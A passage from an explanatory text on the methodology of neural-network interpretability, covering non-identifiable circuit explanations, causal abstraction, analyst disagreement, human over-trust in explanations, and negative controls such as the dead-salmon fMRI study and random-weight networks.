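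| Both 0 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| One is 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A unit detects "not both" if a reader counts any activity above 0 as "on", but "neither" if the reader counts only activity above 1. So one explanation is that unit 1 detects "not both", unit 2 detects "neither", and the output is 1 when unit 1 is on and unit 2 is off. Another explanation swaps the two roles, and both fit every ordinary run.

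Patching can distinguish between these explanations. If a researcher copies unit 1's value from a run with two 0s into a run with two 1s, the output becomes 6, which is clearly on. The original explanation predicts this, but the swapped one predicts that the output stays off.

### Too little evidence or too many causes

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes two sources of non-identifiability. Underspecification means there is too little evidence to choose between the candidate explanations. Someone who has seen only ordinary runs of the two-unit network is in this position. Overdetermination means the system contains several causes, each enough to produce the behaviour on its own.

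The paper's example of overdetermination is a network that copies its input into two parts, A and B, and outputs 1 if either part is 1. The table compares the network's output with the predictions of three circuits, with everything outside each circuit held at 0.

| Test | Network | A alone | B alone | A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Input 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Input 0, A set to 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
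| Input 0, B set to 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

All three circuits fit perfectly on ordinary inputs. Preferring the smallest circuit leaves a tie between A alone and B alone, which are mirror images and each omit half the mechanism. Only the tests that set A and B separately identify the complete circuit.

The paper recommends restricting the kinds of explanation allowed, for example to simple ones, when the problem is underspecification, and making more targeted interventions when it is overdetermination. The division isn't strict, since an intervention also distinguished between the explanations in the two-unit network. In a large network, it is hard to know which interventions will distinguish the candidate explanations, because a redundant pathway may work only on some inputs.

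### Four ways for an explanation to fail

The paper distinguishes non-identifiability from three other failures because they need different remedies. One is estimation error, a wrong or unstable result caused by limited data or poor statistics. The dead salmon seemed to show brain activity because the analysis tested many points in the scan without correcting for the number of tests. If someone tests 1,000 unrelated quantities at the 5 per cent level, about 50 will appear significant by chance. The remedy is standard statistical practice, such as correcting for the number of tests and reporting how much the result varies with different data or random seeds.

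Misspecification means that even the best explanation of the allowed kind fits badly. For example, the best formula for XOR as a weighted sum of A and B plus a constant gives 0.5 for every input. The paper recommends reporting the remaining error, which indicates whether the allowed kind of explanation is adequate.

A large error doesn't always mean misspecification. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) tested how closely sparse autoencoders match GPT-2 when the wording of a sentence changes, and found a worse match in later layers. But when they retrained the autoencoder for layer 6, the largest error they could not rule out fell by about 90 per cent, so the original autoencoder had not been the best of its kind.

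Better statistics cannot resolve non-identifiability. In the network with two sufficient parts, all three circuits would fit a million more ordinary runs as well as they fit the first two. Researchers can ask questions that distinguish the candidates, and if more than one remains, the paper recommends reporting all of them instead of picking one.

The remaining failure is to measure one thing and claim another. Researchers often train a probe, a simple program that predicts some property from a network's internal activity, and conclude from its success that the network computes that property. *The Dead Salmons* describes a probe that predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names in the language model Pythia-160M. The probe already explained about 45 per cent of the variation using only the embeddings, before any later layer had processed the names, so those layers had not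 computed that information. The proposed remedy is to compare the result with a suitable null model, such as the same network with random layers.

### Counting the explanations

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted the explanations that pass the usual tests in networks small enough to search exhaustively. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR and tried two common strategies for explaining it.

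One strategy is to find a circuit and then interpret it. The researchers ran every possible circuit on its own and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. For each of these circuits, they then looked for every interpretation of its units as logic gates that was consistent with the units' activity. The circuits had about 536 such interpretations each on average, or more than 45,000 in total.

The other strategy is to choose an algorithm and look for it in the network. The researchers took two algorithms for XOR and tried to match each one's intermediate steps to groups of units. They called a match perfect if copying values from one run to another always had the same effect on the network as on the algorithm. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

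They repeated the search on networks trained to compute various logic gates. As the hidden layers grew from two to five units, the median number of circuit readings per network rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit reading, and fewer than 2 per cent had exactly one match. Networks trained on several gates at once had fewer explanations, but the number stopped falling at four gates.

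These counts overstate how much the explanations disagree. Méloux and colleagues list all 24 readings of one circuit from another XOR network, but these contain only six different ways of dividing the units' activity into 0s and 1s. The readings otherwise differ only in gates that give the same results whenever the network runs normally. For example, if P means "not both" and Q means "neither", then "P or Q" always equals P, but the list counts "P or Q" and P as different gates. Two of the four algorithms that passed the intervention test in that network also differ only in which value of a unit they call 1.

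But some of the disagreements are real. The six remaining readings include pairs that swap "not both" and "neither" between two units, as in the two-unit network above. The problem also occurs in networks that don't compute logic gates. The researchers trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

### Matching any algorithm to any network

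The intervention test in that study comes from the theory of causal abstraction, which says that an algorithm explains a network if the network's internal states can be translated into the algorithm's states so that matching interventions have matching effects. Distributed alignment search, the method in the patching dispute, looks for linear translations, which use directions in the network's activity, but the theory doesn't require the translation to be linear.

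Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that any algorithm for a task can be matched to essentially any network that performs the same task, if there is no limit on how complex the translation between them can be. The proof assumes, among other things, that each layer keeps different inputs distinguishable and can lead to every possible output. Roughly speaking, the translation can then act as a lookup table that identifies the input from the network's activity and looks up what the algorithm would have calculated. After an intervention, it selects activity that leads to the answer the algorithm requires. We therefore learn nothing from such a match about how the network works.

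The theorem covers only networks that perform the task, but Sutter and colleagues also experimented with networks that cannot. The task, as in the GPT-2 patching experiment, was to complete a sentence with the correct one of two names. Their algorithm records whether the repeated name came first or second, then outputs the other name. They tried to match it to Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million weights, using an invertible neural network as the translation. The score was the share of interventions after which the model gave the same answer as the algorithm.

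Models of every size scored 100 per cent with random weights. The largest model began to do the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but the most complex translation scored nearly 100 per cent throughout training. The scores of linear translations rose roughly in line with the model's ability and came close to 100 per cent only once it was fully trained.

The false matches scored low on test sentences containing names that the translation had not seen in training. The translation had apparently memorised how to handle particular names, so testing on new ones is a useful check for false matches.

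Allowing only linear translations also avoids the theorem. But it assumes the network stores the relevant information linearly, and researchers may not know whether it does. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complex a translation may be. Even linear translations sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy on the task, which suggests they can learn part of the task themselves.

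### When analysts make different choices

Analysts rarely see all the explanations that fit, because each usually follows one procedure and gets one answer. In a 2020 study that *The Dead Salmons* cites as influential, Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues gave 70 teams the same brain scans and the same nine hypotheses to test. No two teams analysed the data the same way, and their conclusions varied considerably.

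Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, ran a similar experiment on circuits, using a program to try the different analyses. European law requires documentation of how high-risk AI systems work, so Mahale tested whether two competent analysts would give a regulator the same account of a model. The model was GPT-2 Small, and the task was again to complete sentences with the right name. Mahale varied seven choices, including the search method, the replacement signals and the score, and took every option from published software.

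Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. Fixed rules summarised each circuit in a short statement about its size and whether it lay mainly in early, middle or late layers. Pairs of circuits had different statements 73.2 per cent of the time. The most common statement (41 per cent) described an extensive circuit in the early layers, and the next (28 per cent) described a small circuit in the late layers.

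Circuit size accounts for much of this disagreement. When Mahale compared only the locations of circuits with the same number of connections, 27.1 per cent of pairs still disagreed. Among random circuits of the same sizes, 38.2 per cent of pairs disagreed, so the search did find some information about location.

The 27 per cent is an average of very different cases. All circuits with 5,000 or more connections led to the same statement, while among circuits with 2,000 or fewer, between 34 and 58 per cent of same-size pairs led to different statements. Agreeing on a single method would help only partly. The choice of score had the largest effect, but using the same score reduced the overall disagreement only from 73 to 59 per cent. Mahale tested one model on one task, and more than half of the circuits came from one of the four scores, so the figures may be quite different for other models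 and tasks.

Analysts must also choose how to compare two circuits. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, compared the ten highest-ranked attention heads in two versions of a model that predicts steps in proofs. The two sets overlapped strongly when the program broke ties between heads by a fixed rule, but much less when it broke them at random. If a program always takes the lowest-numbered head in a tie, for instance, two circuits can appear to share heads that neither model particularly relies on.

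### Can different circuits express one mechanism?

Two different circuits may also be partial descriptions of the same mechanism. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, tested this with a copying task. The model sees a sequence such as A B C D, then some other words, then A B C again, and should continue with D. The researchers varied only how common the words were, using four frequency bands and a mixed condition. They drew three fresh samples for each and extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models.

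In the largest model, circuits for different frequency bands shared on average 37 per cent of their combined connections. But two circuits for the same band shared only 38 per cent, so most of the difference between circuits came from the search and the sample of words.

The researchers then added the connections found for only one band to those shared by all the conditions. The added connections helped with the other bands 81 to 97 per cent as much as with their own. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most conditions were enough to recover at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance. Copying internal activity between inputs from different bands also indicated that the model processed them in the same way.

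A positive control makes this result more convincing. The researchers trained small models to follow two different rules, copying from the prompt or answering from memory, and confirmed that six of them used different parts for each rule. The same tests detected the difference in these models.

However, the circuits were not fully interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits found with rarer words were 92 per cent accurate on common words, but circuits found with common words were 72 per cent accurate on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to the circuits for rarer words being larger. They also say their tests could miss very small differences, or differences in how the model treats particular word positions.

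Mahale argues that the disagreements in GPT-2 don't come from interchangeable circuits, because interchangeable circuits should get the same prompts right. Pairs of circuits agreed on 60 per cent of prompts, which is barely more than chance would produce. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.015, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

This figure is less decisive than it seems. The smallest circuits were right only about half the time, so they probably contain little of the mechanism. The largest were right about 95 per cent of the time. Two circuits that accurate, with unrelated errors, would agree on about 90 per cent of prompts but have a kappa of 0, because kappa depends on whether their mistakes coincide. Bayat Makou and colleagues' circuits were mostly accurate, but they came mainly from one search method, so the agreement among them doesn't show that all of Mahale's methods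 would find the same mechanism. Neither study justifies treating a single extracted circuit as the only correct one.

### Explanations for a stated purpose

On the pragmatic view, an explanation need only answer a stated set of questions. *The Dead Salmons* develops this view into a procedure. Researchers state which questions matter and how much, what kinds of explanation they allow, and how they measure error. The best explanation e is then the one with the lowest average error,

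L(e) = average of D(true answer, answer from e)

where the average runs over the questions and D measures how far apart the two answers are. In the network with two sufficient parts, A alone gets one of the four tests in the table wrong, so its average error is 0.25. The complete circuit scores 0. If the only questions are the two about ordinary inputs, both score 0.

A alone is a good explanation if the goal is only to predict the output. But disabling A won't stop the behaviour, because B is enough to produce it. Méloux and colleagues interpret the dispute over patching illusions in the same way, since Wu and colleagues could defend their method as useful for predicting and controlling a model.

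The procedure requires researchers to state which questions they chose, but it doesn't prevent them from choosing questions that favour their preferred explanation. *The Dead Salmons* argues that people who think a network implements one particular algorithm, and that the aim should be to find it, still need evidence that singles it out. Méloux and colleagues point out that the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe the world in terms of different quantities but make identical predictions.

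The pragmatic view is harder to apply when an outsider, such as a regulator, has to rely on the explanation. For such cases, Mahale proposes that whoever submits a statement should list all the defensible analyses and report how many support it. The loosest standard in the study requires at least 80 per cent of the analyses to agree, but only 41 per cent supported the most common statement about GPT-2. Agreement alone would not make a statement true, though, since random circuits with 1,000 or more connections also all led to the same statement.

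## Why do wrong explanations convince careful people?

When several incompatible explanations fit the same evidence, an analyst who has seen only one can easily mistake it for the truth because it is convincing. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that people can judge only how plausible an explanation is, because anyone who knew the model well enough to judge the explanation's faithfulness wouldn't need it.

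Jacovi and Goldberg also warn against using people's decisions as a test of faithfulness. They imagine a tool that highlights random meaningful words when a model's answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights, so they make better decisions, even though the highlights don't show how the model reached its answers. Researchers still have no agreed alternative. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), existing tests of faithfulness rest on different assumptions, and their conclusions can vary between tasks and models.

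### Data scientists and planted errors

In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company examine a model that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 in 1994. Six used a generalised additive model, which adds up a separate effect for each input and plots each as a curve. The other five used SHAP. The researchers had planted errors in the data. For example, they changed the age of 10 per cent of the high earners to 38, the average age, as a careless analyst might when filling in missing values. This made the model's predictions jump at age 38, and the tools' charts showed the jump.

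Only four of the 11 people questioned it. One of the other seven said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it". One person noticed that the same type of job appeared under three names. On average, participants found 2.5 of the six problems, even though the researchers counted any sign of confusion or suspicion as a success. Yet they rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

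In this case the charts were right about the model, which did treat 38 as special. The mistake was to accept the jump as a fact about income. To test the effect of wrong charts, Kaur and colleagues surveyed 197 data scientists and showed about half of them charts with rearranged input names, so that the least important inputs appeared to be the most important. These participants were about as confident that the explanations were reasonable as those who saw the correct charts. One of them decided after going through the charts that the results made "actual sense". The group shown the false charts had less confidence in the model but rated it just as ready for use.

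For each of the three kinds of chart, fewer than 6 per cent of participants could accurately say what the scores on its axis meant. People with more experience of machine learning read the charts more accurately and were less willing to put the model into use, though the researchers had not planned this analysis. The survey also gave participants no way to explore the data themselves, which probably made it harder to confirm a suspicion.

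### Can users spot a faulty model?

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020), 54 people acted as quality testers for a company selling software that recognises animals. They saw photographs of dogs, the model's answers and heat maps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model for sale. The typical rating was 3 or 4 for a sound model, depending on the kind of heat map, and 1 or 2 for a model trained with some wrong labels. But participants recognised the faulty model mainly by its wrong answers rather than its heat maps.

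They were less sure about a model that had learned to rely on the background of the photographs. Most said the heat map did not highlight the part of the image they expected, yet typical ratings were 2 or 3, and some people still recommended the model. Adebayo and colleagues point out that the task may have encouraged people to rely on the answers, because many people can recognise a dog's breed. It is unclear whether people would do the same with, say, X-rays.

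A larger study, *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022), tested whether it helps to know what to look for. About half of its 200 participants had trained a model before. The researchers told one group that the model might rely on a false cue, such as a tag in the corner of the image, and told the other group nothing. Participants saw a heat map, a ranking of influential training examples, a test of how strongly the model responds to named concepts, or only the model's answers.

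None of the explanations helped people who didn't know about the possible false cues to detect that a model relied on one. Among people who did know, only the concept test helped, and only when the cue was visible. Such a test can confirm a suspicion, but someone first has to think of the right concept. Heat maps are risky even for confirming a suspicion, because the researchers found that these maps can make a model appear to rely on a cue when it doesn't.

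*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may reveal unknown cues after all. It scores explanation methods by comparing models that rely on a false cue with models that don't. This is compatible with the user study because an explanation can contain information that people fail to use. Users also rarely have a copy of the model that doesn't rely on the false cue to compare with their own.

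### Explanations in words

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) tested how explanations written by language models affect people's judgments of whether an AI system's answers are correct. Participants accepted more answers as correct when they also saw the model's reasoning or an explanation written afterwards. They accepted especially many wrong answers when the explanation argued only for the answer. The share of accepted answers that were wrong was lowest when the explanation gave arguments both for and against. Each condition had only 25 participants, but arguments on both sides are easy to add.

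Experience with AI protects people only partly. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) looked at cases in which an AI system disagreed with a person's first choice. When the system was wrong and its explanation was in text, people without AI experience switched to its answer 73.3 per cent of the time, compared with 36.9 per cent for people with experience. But when the explanation was a bar chart, experienced people switched to the wrong answer 59 per cent of the time.

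### The illusion of explanatory depth

People also overestimate how well they understand everyday things. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes the standard experiment, which Rozenblit and Keil published in 2002. Participants learned what shallow, partial and deep understanding look like, then rated from 1 to 7 how well they understood how 48 things work, such as zips and can openers. They then explained in writing, step by step, how four of them work, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and rated themselves again.

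People's ratings of their own understanding fell once they had tried to explain. Rozenblit and Keil called this overestimation the illusion of explanatory depth. It was larger for mechanisms than for film plots, facts such as capital cities, or procedures such as cooking pasta. One reason, according to *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*, may be that people confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how its parts produce its behaviour. Someone who can do up a zip may feel they know how it works, and an analyst who can predict when a feature is active may similarly feel they know what the network does with it.

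*Broad effects of shallow understanding* reports three preregistered studies in which trying to explain one thing also lowered people's ratings of their knowledge of unrelated things. After explaining a zip, for example, they said they knew less about how snow forms. This casts doubt on the usual account, that explaining a zip makes people notice the gaps in their knowledge of zips. Writing out an explanation may therefore make people more modest in general without showing them which part of the explanation is wrong.

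These experiments mostly concern everyday objects, but *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009) argued that scientists may have the same illusion. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* (Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil, 2026) gives an example from the 1690s. Samuel Pepys asked Isaac Newton which was most likely: at least one six from six dice, at least two from twelve, or at least three from eighteen. Newton correctly calculated that it was the first, but the reason he gave was wrong. The same reasoning would have produced wrong answers to slightly different versions of the question.

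Shiffrin and colleagues think precise mathematical models tend to strengthen the illusion of understanding, because people take accurate predictions as a sign that they understand the cause. *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding* (Heck, 2026) instead recommends using formal models to expose the illusion, along with preregistration, in which researchers record their hypotheses and planned analyses before they see the results. These views are compatible because a precise model makes failures easier to see, even though its successes can make people too confident about the cause.

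### Irrelevant neuroscience

Irrelevant detail can also make an explanation more satisfying. In 2008 Weisberg and colleagues asked people to rate explanations of psychological findings. One finding was that people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that people have trouble taking another person's point of view. The bad one repeated that people make more mistakes when they judge what others know. Some versions also said that brain scans link the effect to circuits in the frontal lobe, which adds nothing to either explanation.

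The participants were 81 people without training, 22 neuroscience students and 48 experts. All three groups preferred the good explanations, but the irrelevant neuroscience led the untrained people and the students to rate the bad ones higher. It did not raise the experts' ratings, and they found good explanations less satisfying with it than without it.

Later results are mixed. In *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment*, Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues (2024) report ratings of the example above from 887 biology and biochemistry students, collected over many years. On a scale from −2 to 2, adding neuroscience lowered the average rating of the good explanation from 0.83 to 0.28 and barely changed that of the bad one, from −0.04 to 0.07. But in their online study of 430 people and 18 different findings, adding neuroscience raised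 the ratings that less expert participants gave. The average ratings of good and bad explanations were surprisingly close, at 0.89 and 0.20 on a scale from −3 to 3, and even some experienced academics rated bad explanations 2 or 3.

Väth and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis of 60 experiments with about 13,800 participants, which found that neuroscience had a mild but highly significant effect. It influenced how satisfied people felt more than it influenced decisions such as jury verdicts. *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations* (Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins, 2015) reports a study of 322 people in which longer explanations were more satisfying whether or not they contained neuroscience.

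The evidence is much weaker for a related claim, that a picture of a brain makes a text more credible. *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image* (Michael, Newman and colleagues, 2013) reports ten replications with nearly 2,000 people. Combined with the original data, they showed a tiny effect that could well be zero. It would therefore be a mistake to assume that heat maps convince people simply because they are pictures.

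### Labelling a result after seeing it

*People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* cites research finding that people can be more satisfied with an explanation when it names the phenomenon, even if the name adds no information. Analysts often name their results after seeing them, when it is easy to find a name or story that fits. One of Kaur and colleagues' participants approved of a model that linked being widowed to a higher income, reasoning that widowed people are more likely to inherit. If the model had linked being widowed to a lower income, the participant could have said that many widowed people are retired. An explanation is not evidence for a result if the opposite result would have been just as easy to explain.

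The same problem arises with the labels that people or language models give to features. Suppose a feature is most active on these three passages:

- "The court put off the hearing until Monday."
- "Rain pushed the launch back to Tuesday."
- "The bank moved its deadline to Friday."

One analyst labels the feature "postponed events" and another labels it "days of the week". Both labels fit all three passages, and more passages of the same kind would not help the analysts choose between them. They need passages that fit one label but not the other.

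| Passage | "Postponed events" predicts | "Days of the week" predicts | Is the feature active? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Rain pushed the launch back to Tuesday." | Active | Active | Yes, strongly |
| "The museum closes on Mondays." | Not active | Active | Yes, weakly |
| "The band put off its tour indefinitely." | Active | Not active | No |

The last two passages count against "postponed events". If the feature had been inactive on both, neither label would have been right, and the feature might have responded only to a new day for a postponed event.

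Analysts are more likely to see such passages if they sample at random. They could draw some passages from all those where the feature is active, even weakly, and others from those where it is inactive. If most mentions of weekdays in ordinary text have nothing to do with postponement, even a small sample would probably reveal the problem.

Blind labelling prevents an analyst who expects to find a feature for planning from letting that expectation affect the label. The people who write the labels don't know what result the researchers hope for, or whether a set of passages comes from the trained network or from a control, such as a random network. If they are just as confident about the control passages, their confidence is not evidence that the trained network has learned anything. But blinding doesn't make the passages less ambiguous. Two blind labellers who see only the three strongest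 passages could still both choose "postponed events".

### Showing the best examples

Researchers also choose which results to show. Suppose an analysis produces 1,000 features, of which only 100 have a clear meaning. A researcher who publishes the six clearest will have six excellent examples. If the researcher picked six at random, the chance of all six being clear would be about one in a million. With 900 clear features, it would be slightly more than half. Six clear examples chosen at random are therefore fairly good evidence that most features are clear, while six chosen for their clarity are almost no evidence of it.

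Choosing the clearest examples is reasonable for showing what a feature looks like. To show how common clear features are, researchers need to report every feature in a random sample, including those that nobody could label, because leaving those out would again show only the best examples.

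## What should a finding be compared with?

A random sample of features shows how many seem clear, but not how many would seem as clear if the network had learned nothing. To find that out, researchers must repeat the analysis on something that lacks the effect. They must choose this comparison carefully, because a finding can look strong against one comparison and worthless against another.

### The dead salmon

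Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) detects changes in blood oxygen, which accompany nerve activity, in thousands of small volumes of the brain called voxels. Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009), in *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, used it to scan a dead salmon. They showed the fish photographs of people in social situations and asked it what the people were feeling. According to their journal article of the same name, they showed it 48 photographs in 12 blocks, with 12 seconds of rest after each block, while the scanner recorded 140 images.

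A standard program then tested every voxel for a difference between the photographs and the rest periods. Bennett and colleagues counted a voxel as active if its p-value was below 0.001 and it belonged to a group of at least three. Of the 8,064 voxels they searched, 16 passed, including a cluster in the salmon's brain cavity.

If nothing in the fish responds, each voxel still has one chance in 1,000 of getting such a p-value, so about 8 of the 8,064 should do so. The chance of at least one, if the voxels are independent, is

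1 − 0.999⁸⁰⁶⁴ ≈ 0.9997

The salmon had twice the expected 8 false positives, but real voxels are not independent. Neighbouring voxels have similar values, partly because the program smooths the images, so false positives tend to clump. The program also did not correct for the similarity between successive images, and without that correction, chance differences can look significant.

Bennett and colleagues then tried two standard corrections. One limits the family-wise error rate, the probability of even one false positive across all the tests. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here gives 0.05/8,064, or about 0.000006. That is stricter than necessary when neighbouring voxels are similar, so the team used a method that accounts for the images' smoothness. The other correction limits the false discovery rate, as ClusterDE does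 for genes. Chance alone would give about 8 active voxels, so roughly half of the 16 found would be false. No voxel remained significant under either correction, even when the team raised the limit from 5 to 25 per cent.

All the major fMRI programs already included these corrections, but many researchers didn't use them. In 2008, 74 per cent of the relevant studies in the journal *NeuroImage* corrected for multiple tests, but only 9 of 42 presenters at one conference session did. Others relied on a strict threshold and a minimum cluster size. Bennett and colleagues cite simulations in which a common version of this rule, p below 0.005 and at least ten voxels, yielded clusters in pure noise almost every time.

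People often cite the salmon as evidence that brain scanning is unreliable. Taylor, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Go Figure*, partly blame the salmon article's only picture of the results, which shows the active voxels before correction. Only the text reports that they disappeared afterwards. Taylor and colleagues scanned another salmon and published pictures of the results before and after correction, including the weaker results that such pictures usually leave out. They point out that a noisy cluster can occasionally survive correction, but a reader who sees equally patchy results all over the image has a reason to distrust that cluster.

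### When the correction itself fails

The salmon shows what happens without a correction. *Cluster failure* (2016), by Anders Eklund, Thomas Nichols and Hans Knutsson, tested whether the corrections work. They took resting scans of 499 people and analysed them as if the people had been doing a task, so any response to the task was a false positive. They ran 3 million of these group analyses with three popular programs and counted how often they produced a false positive despite a correction meant to keep the family-wise error rate at 5 per cent.

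The corrections for single voxels kept the false-positive rate below 5 per cent, but those for clusters often didn't. In cluster analysis, the program first keeps all voxels below some p-value, then tests whether any group of neighbouring voxels among them is larger than chance would produce. With an initial threshold of 0.01, false positives occurred in 50 per cent or more of the analyses. Nichols wrote in *Errata for Cluster failure* (NISOx blog, 2016) that a threshold of 0.001 was much better, though the rate was still almost always above 5 per cent.

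The cause was an inaccurate null model. To calculate how large a cluster can become by chance, the programs assumed that the similarity between voxels falls off with distance along a bell curve, and that images are equally smooth throughout the brain. *Cluster failure revisited* (Eklund, Knutsson and Nichols, 2018) explains that in real scans the similarity extends much further and the smoothness varies, so large clusters occur by chance more often than the programs calculated. A permutation test avoids both assumptions. When comparing two groups, it randomly reassigns people to the groups, records the largest cluster, and repeats this many times. Its error rate was close to 5 per cent in these comparisons, though not always in analyses of a single group.

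Many news reports said the problem affected 40,000 studies, a figure from the original article that Nichols came to regret. He roughly estimated that about 3,500 papers had used cluster correction with a threshold of 0.01 or looser, and that 13,000 had used no correction at all. Even those 3,500 were not necessarily wrong, since a strong effect would survive a better test. *Analysis of family‐wise error rates in statistical parametric mapping* replies that cluster analysis fails only with a loose first threshold, and that this was already well known. But many researchers evidently didn't know this or ignored it.

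### Random networks

For a neural network, the nearest equivalent of the dead salmon is the same network with random weights. Adebayo and colleagues used such networks to test heat maps, and Heap and colleagues used them to test sparse autoencoders. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a simple demonstration with BERT, an older Google language model. The paper ran 300 texts from film reviews through a randomly weighted BERT and averaged the network's activity over each text. It then tested whether each principal component of the activity in each layer correlated with the review's sentiment (positive or negative). Several correlations had p-values below 0.05. A probe trained to predict sentiment from the activity also did better than guessing.

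The correlations have the same problem as the salmon result, and the authors expect a correction for multiple tests to remove them. The probe is a harder problem. Even a random network's activity is somewhat different for texts containing "awful", and the probe can learn that these texts tend to be negative reviews. It may therefore reliably do better than guessing even though the network has learned nothing about films or feelings.

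The paper's appendix proposes comparing the trained network with random ones instead of with guessing. Researchers run the whole analysis on the trained network and on many random versions of it, and calculate

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (1 + number of random networks)

M3C calculates its p-values for clusters in the same way, with artificial data sets in place of random networks. The formula adds 1 to both counts because, if training made no difference to the score, the trained network would be just one more member of the group. Among 19 random networks and one trained one, it would then come first one time in 20 by luck. The lowest possible p-value with 19 random networks is therefore 1/20, or 0.05. With 20, it is 1/21, or about 0.048, which is just below 0.05.

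Researchers need more random networks if they test several things at once. Testing each of BERT's 12 layers separately, for example, lowers the Bonferroni threshold to 0.05/12, or about 0.004, which requires at least 239 random networks. Testing 1,000 features would require 19,999. Recording only the best score in each random network and comparing the trained network's best score with those takes less compute. The permutation test for brain scans uses the largest cluster in much the same way.

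The paper applies the test to three kinds of probe, with 100 random networks each. For sentiment in film reviews, every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than the random networks, although the later layers showed a rising trend. For parts of speech, such as noun and verb, only the middle layers did significantly better than the random networks. The third probe, for the locations of places, was tested on Pythia-160M, and the random versions kept the trained embeddings. Their random layers reduced the explained variation from 45 to about 38 per cent by the end of the network, while the trained layers remained clearly above that level, so in this case training had contributed something beyond the embeddings.

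### What the comparison should keep

Researchers can choose between several negative controls for a probe. Each keeps different things from the original analysis and so tests a different claim.

| Comparison | What it keeps | What a better score suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | The trained network and its activity | The activity carries information about the property |
| Random weights throughout | The layout and the texts | Training helped somewhere |
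| Random layers after trained embeddings | The layout, the texts and the embeddings | Training the later layers helped |
| Networks trained on other tasks | The layout and the general effects of training | Training on this task helped |

Shuffling is popular because it is easy, but it can destroy too much of the data's structure. *PHYSSAE* (Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar, 2026) studied networks trained to solve equations in physics. Such a network takes a position and a time and returns, for example, the speed of a fluid there. The paper tested whether the network's internal activity followed physical quantities such as the steepness of the solution. When the researchers shuffled these quantities across positions and times, every quantity passed the test, with a correlation to the activity more than five standard deviations above the shuffled ones.

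Both the activity and the physical quantities change smoothly, and smooth curves often correlate by accident. Two unrelated quantities that each rise at a constant rate over 100 points have a correlation of 1. Shuffling one of them typically leaves a correlation within about 0.1 of zero, so the original correlation seems extraordinary.

Patil and colleagues instead used 20 comparison networks, 5 untrained and 15 trained on other equations, all of which also produce smooth activity. They required a finding to score above the 95th percentile of these networks. For the Burgers equation, which describes a simplified fluid, a probe explained 66 per cent of the variation in the diffusion term, while the 95th percentile for the comparison networks was 8 per cent. Such a large gap is convincing, but the rule is a little lenient for close cases. With 20 comparison networks, a finding can pass even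 if one of them scores higher, and the formula above then gives 2/21, or about 0.095.

A comparison can also omit something less obvious than smoothness. In *Attribution-Based Diagnostics for Single-Cell Foundation Models*, Rezaei Jafari, Lazard and colleagues (2026) simulated cells with 128 genes and a known network of which gene regulates which. They trained a model to predict the effect of changing one gene, then used layer-wise relevance propagation, one of the heat map methods, to look for the genes that the changed gene regulates directly.

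One test simulated a researcher who knows only a few of the true links, those to the genes that responded most strongly. The method did clearly better than with randomly chosen targets, and better than when the records of which gene had been changed were mixed up. Both comparisons seem reasonable, but the method did not do significantly better on the true network than on randomly rewired networks in which every gene kept its number of incoming and outgoing links. It had identified genes that respond strongly, but not which of them the changed gene regulates directly.

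When the team used all the true links, one version of the method did beat all 999 rewired networks. The p-value was 0.001, the smallest possible with that many networks.

### How a comparison can go wrong

Keeping each item's number of links was right for the genes, but it can also remove the effect researchers are looking for. In *Testing Central Structure for Complex Networks*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether a network of connected points, such as people and their friendships, has a centre. They built 20 networks with dominant hubs and 20 without, and added 55 real networks where the true answer is unknown. They gave each network a score that rises when links concentrate around a few points, and compared it with the scores of 1,000 random networks. They did this for each of four kinds of random network.

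| What the random networks keep | Centre found in networks with hubs (of 20) | Centre found in networks without hubs (of 20) | Centre found in real networks (of 55) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total number of links | 20 | 1 | 52 |
| Each point's number of links, on average | 12 | 0 | 19 |
| Each point's number of links, exactly | 1 | 1 | 31 |
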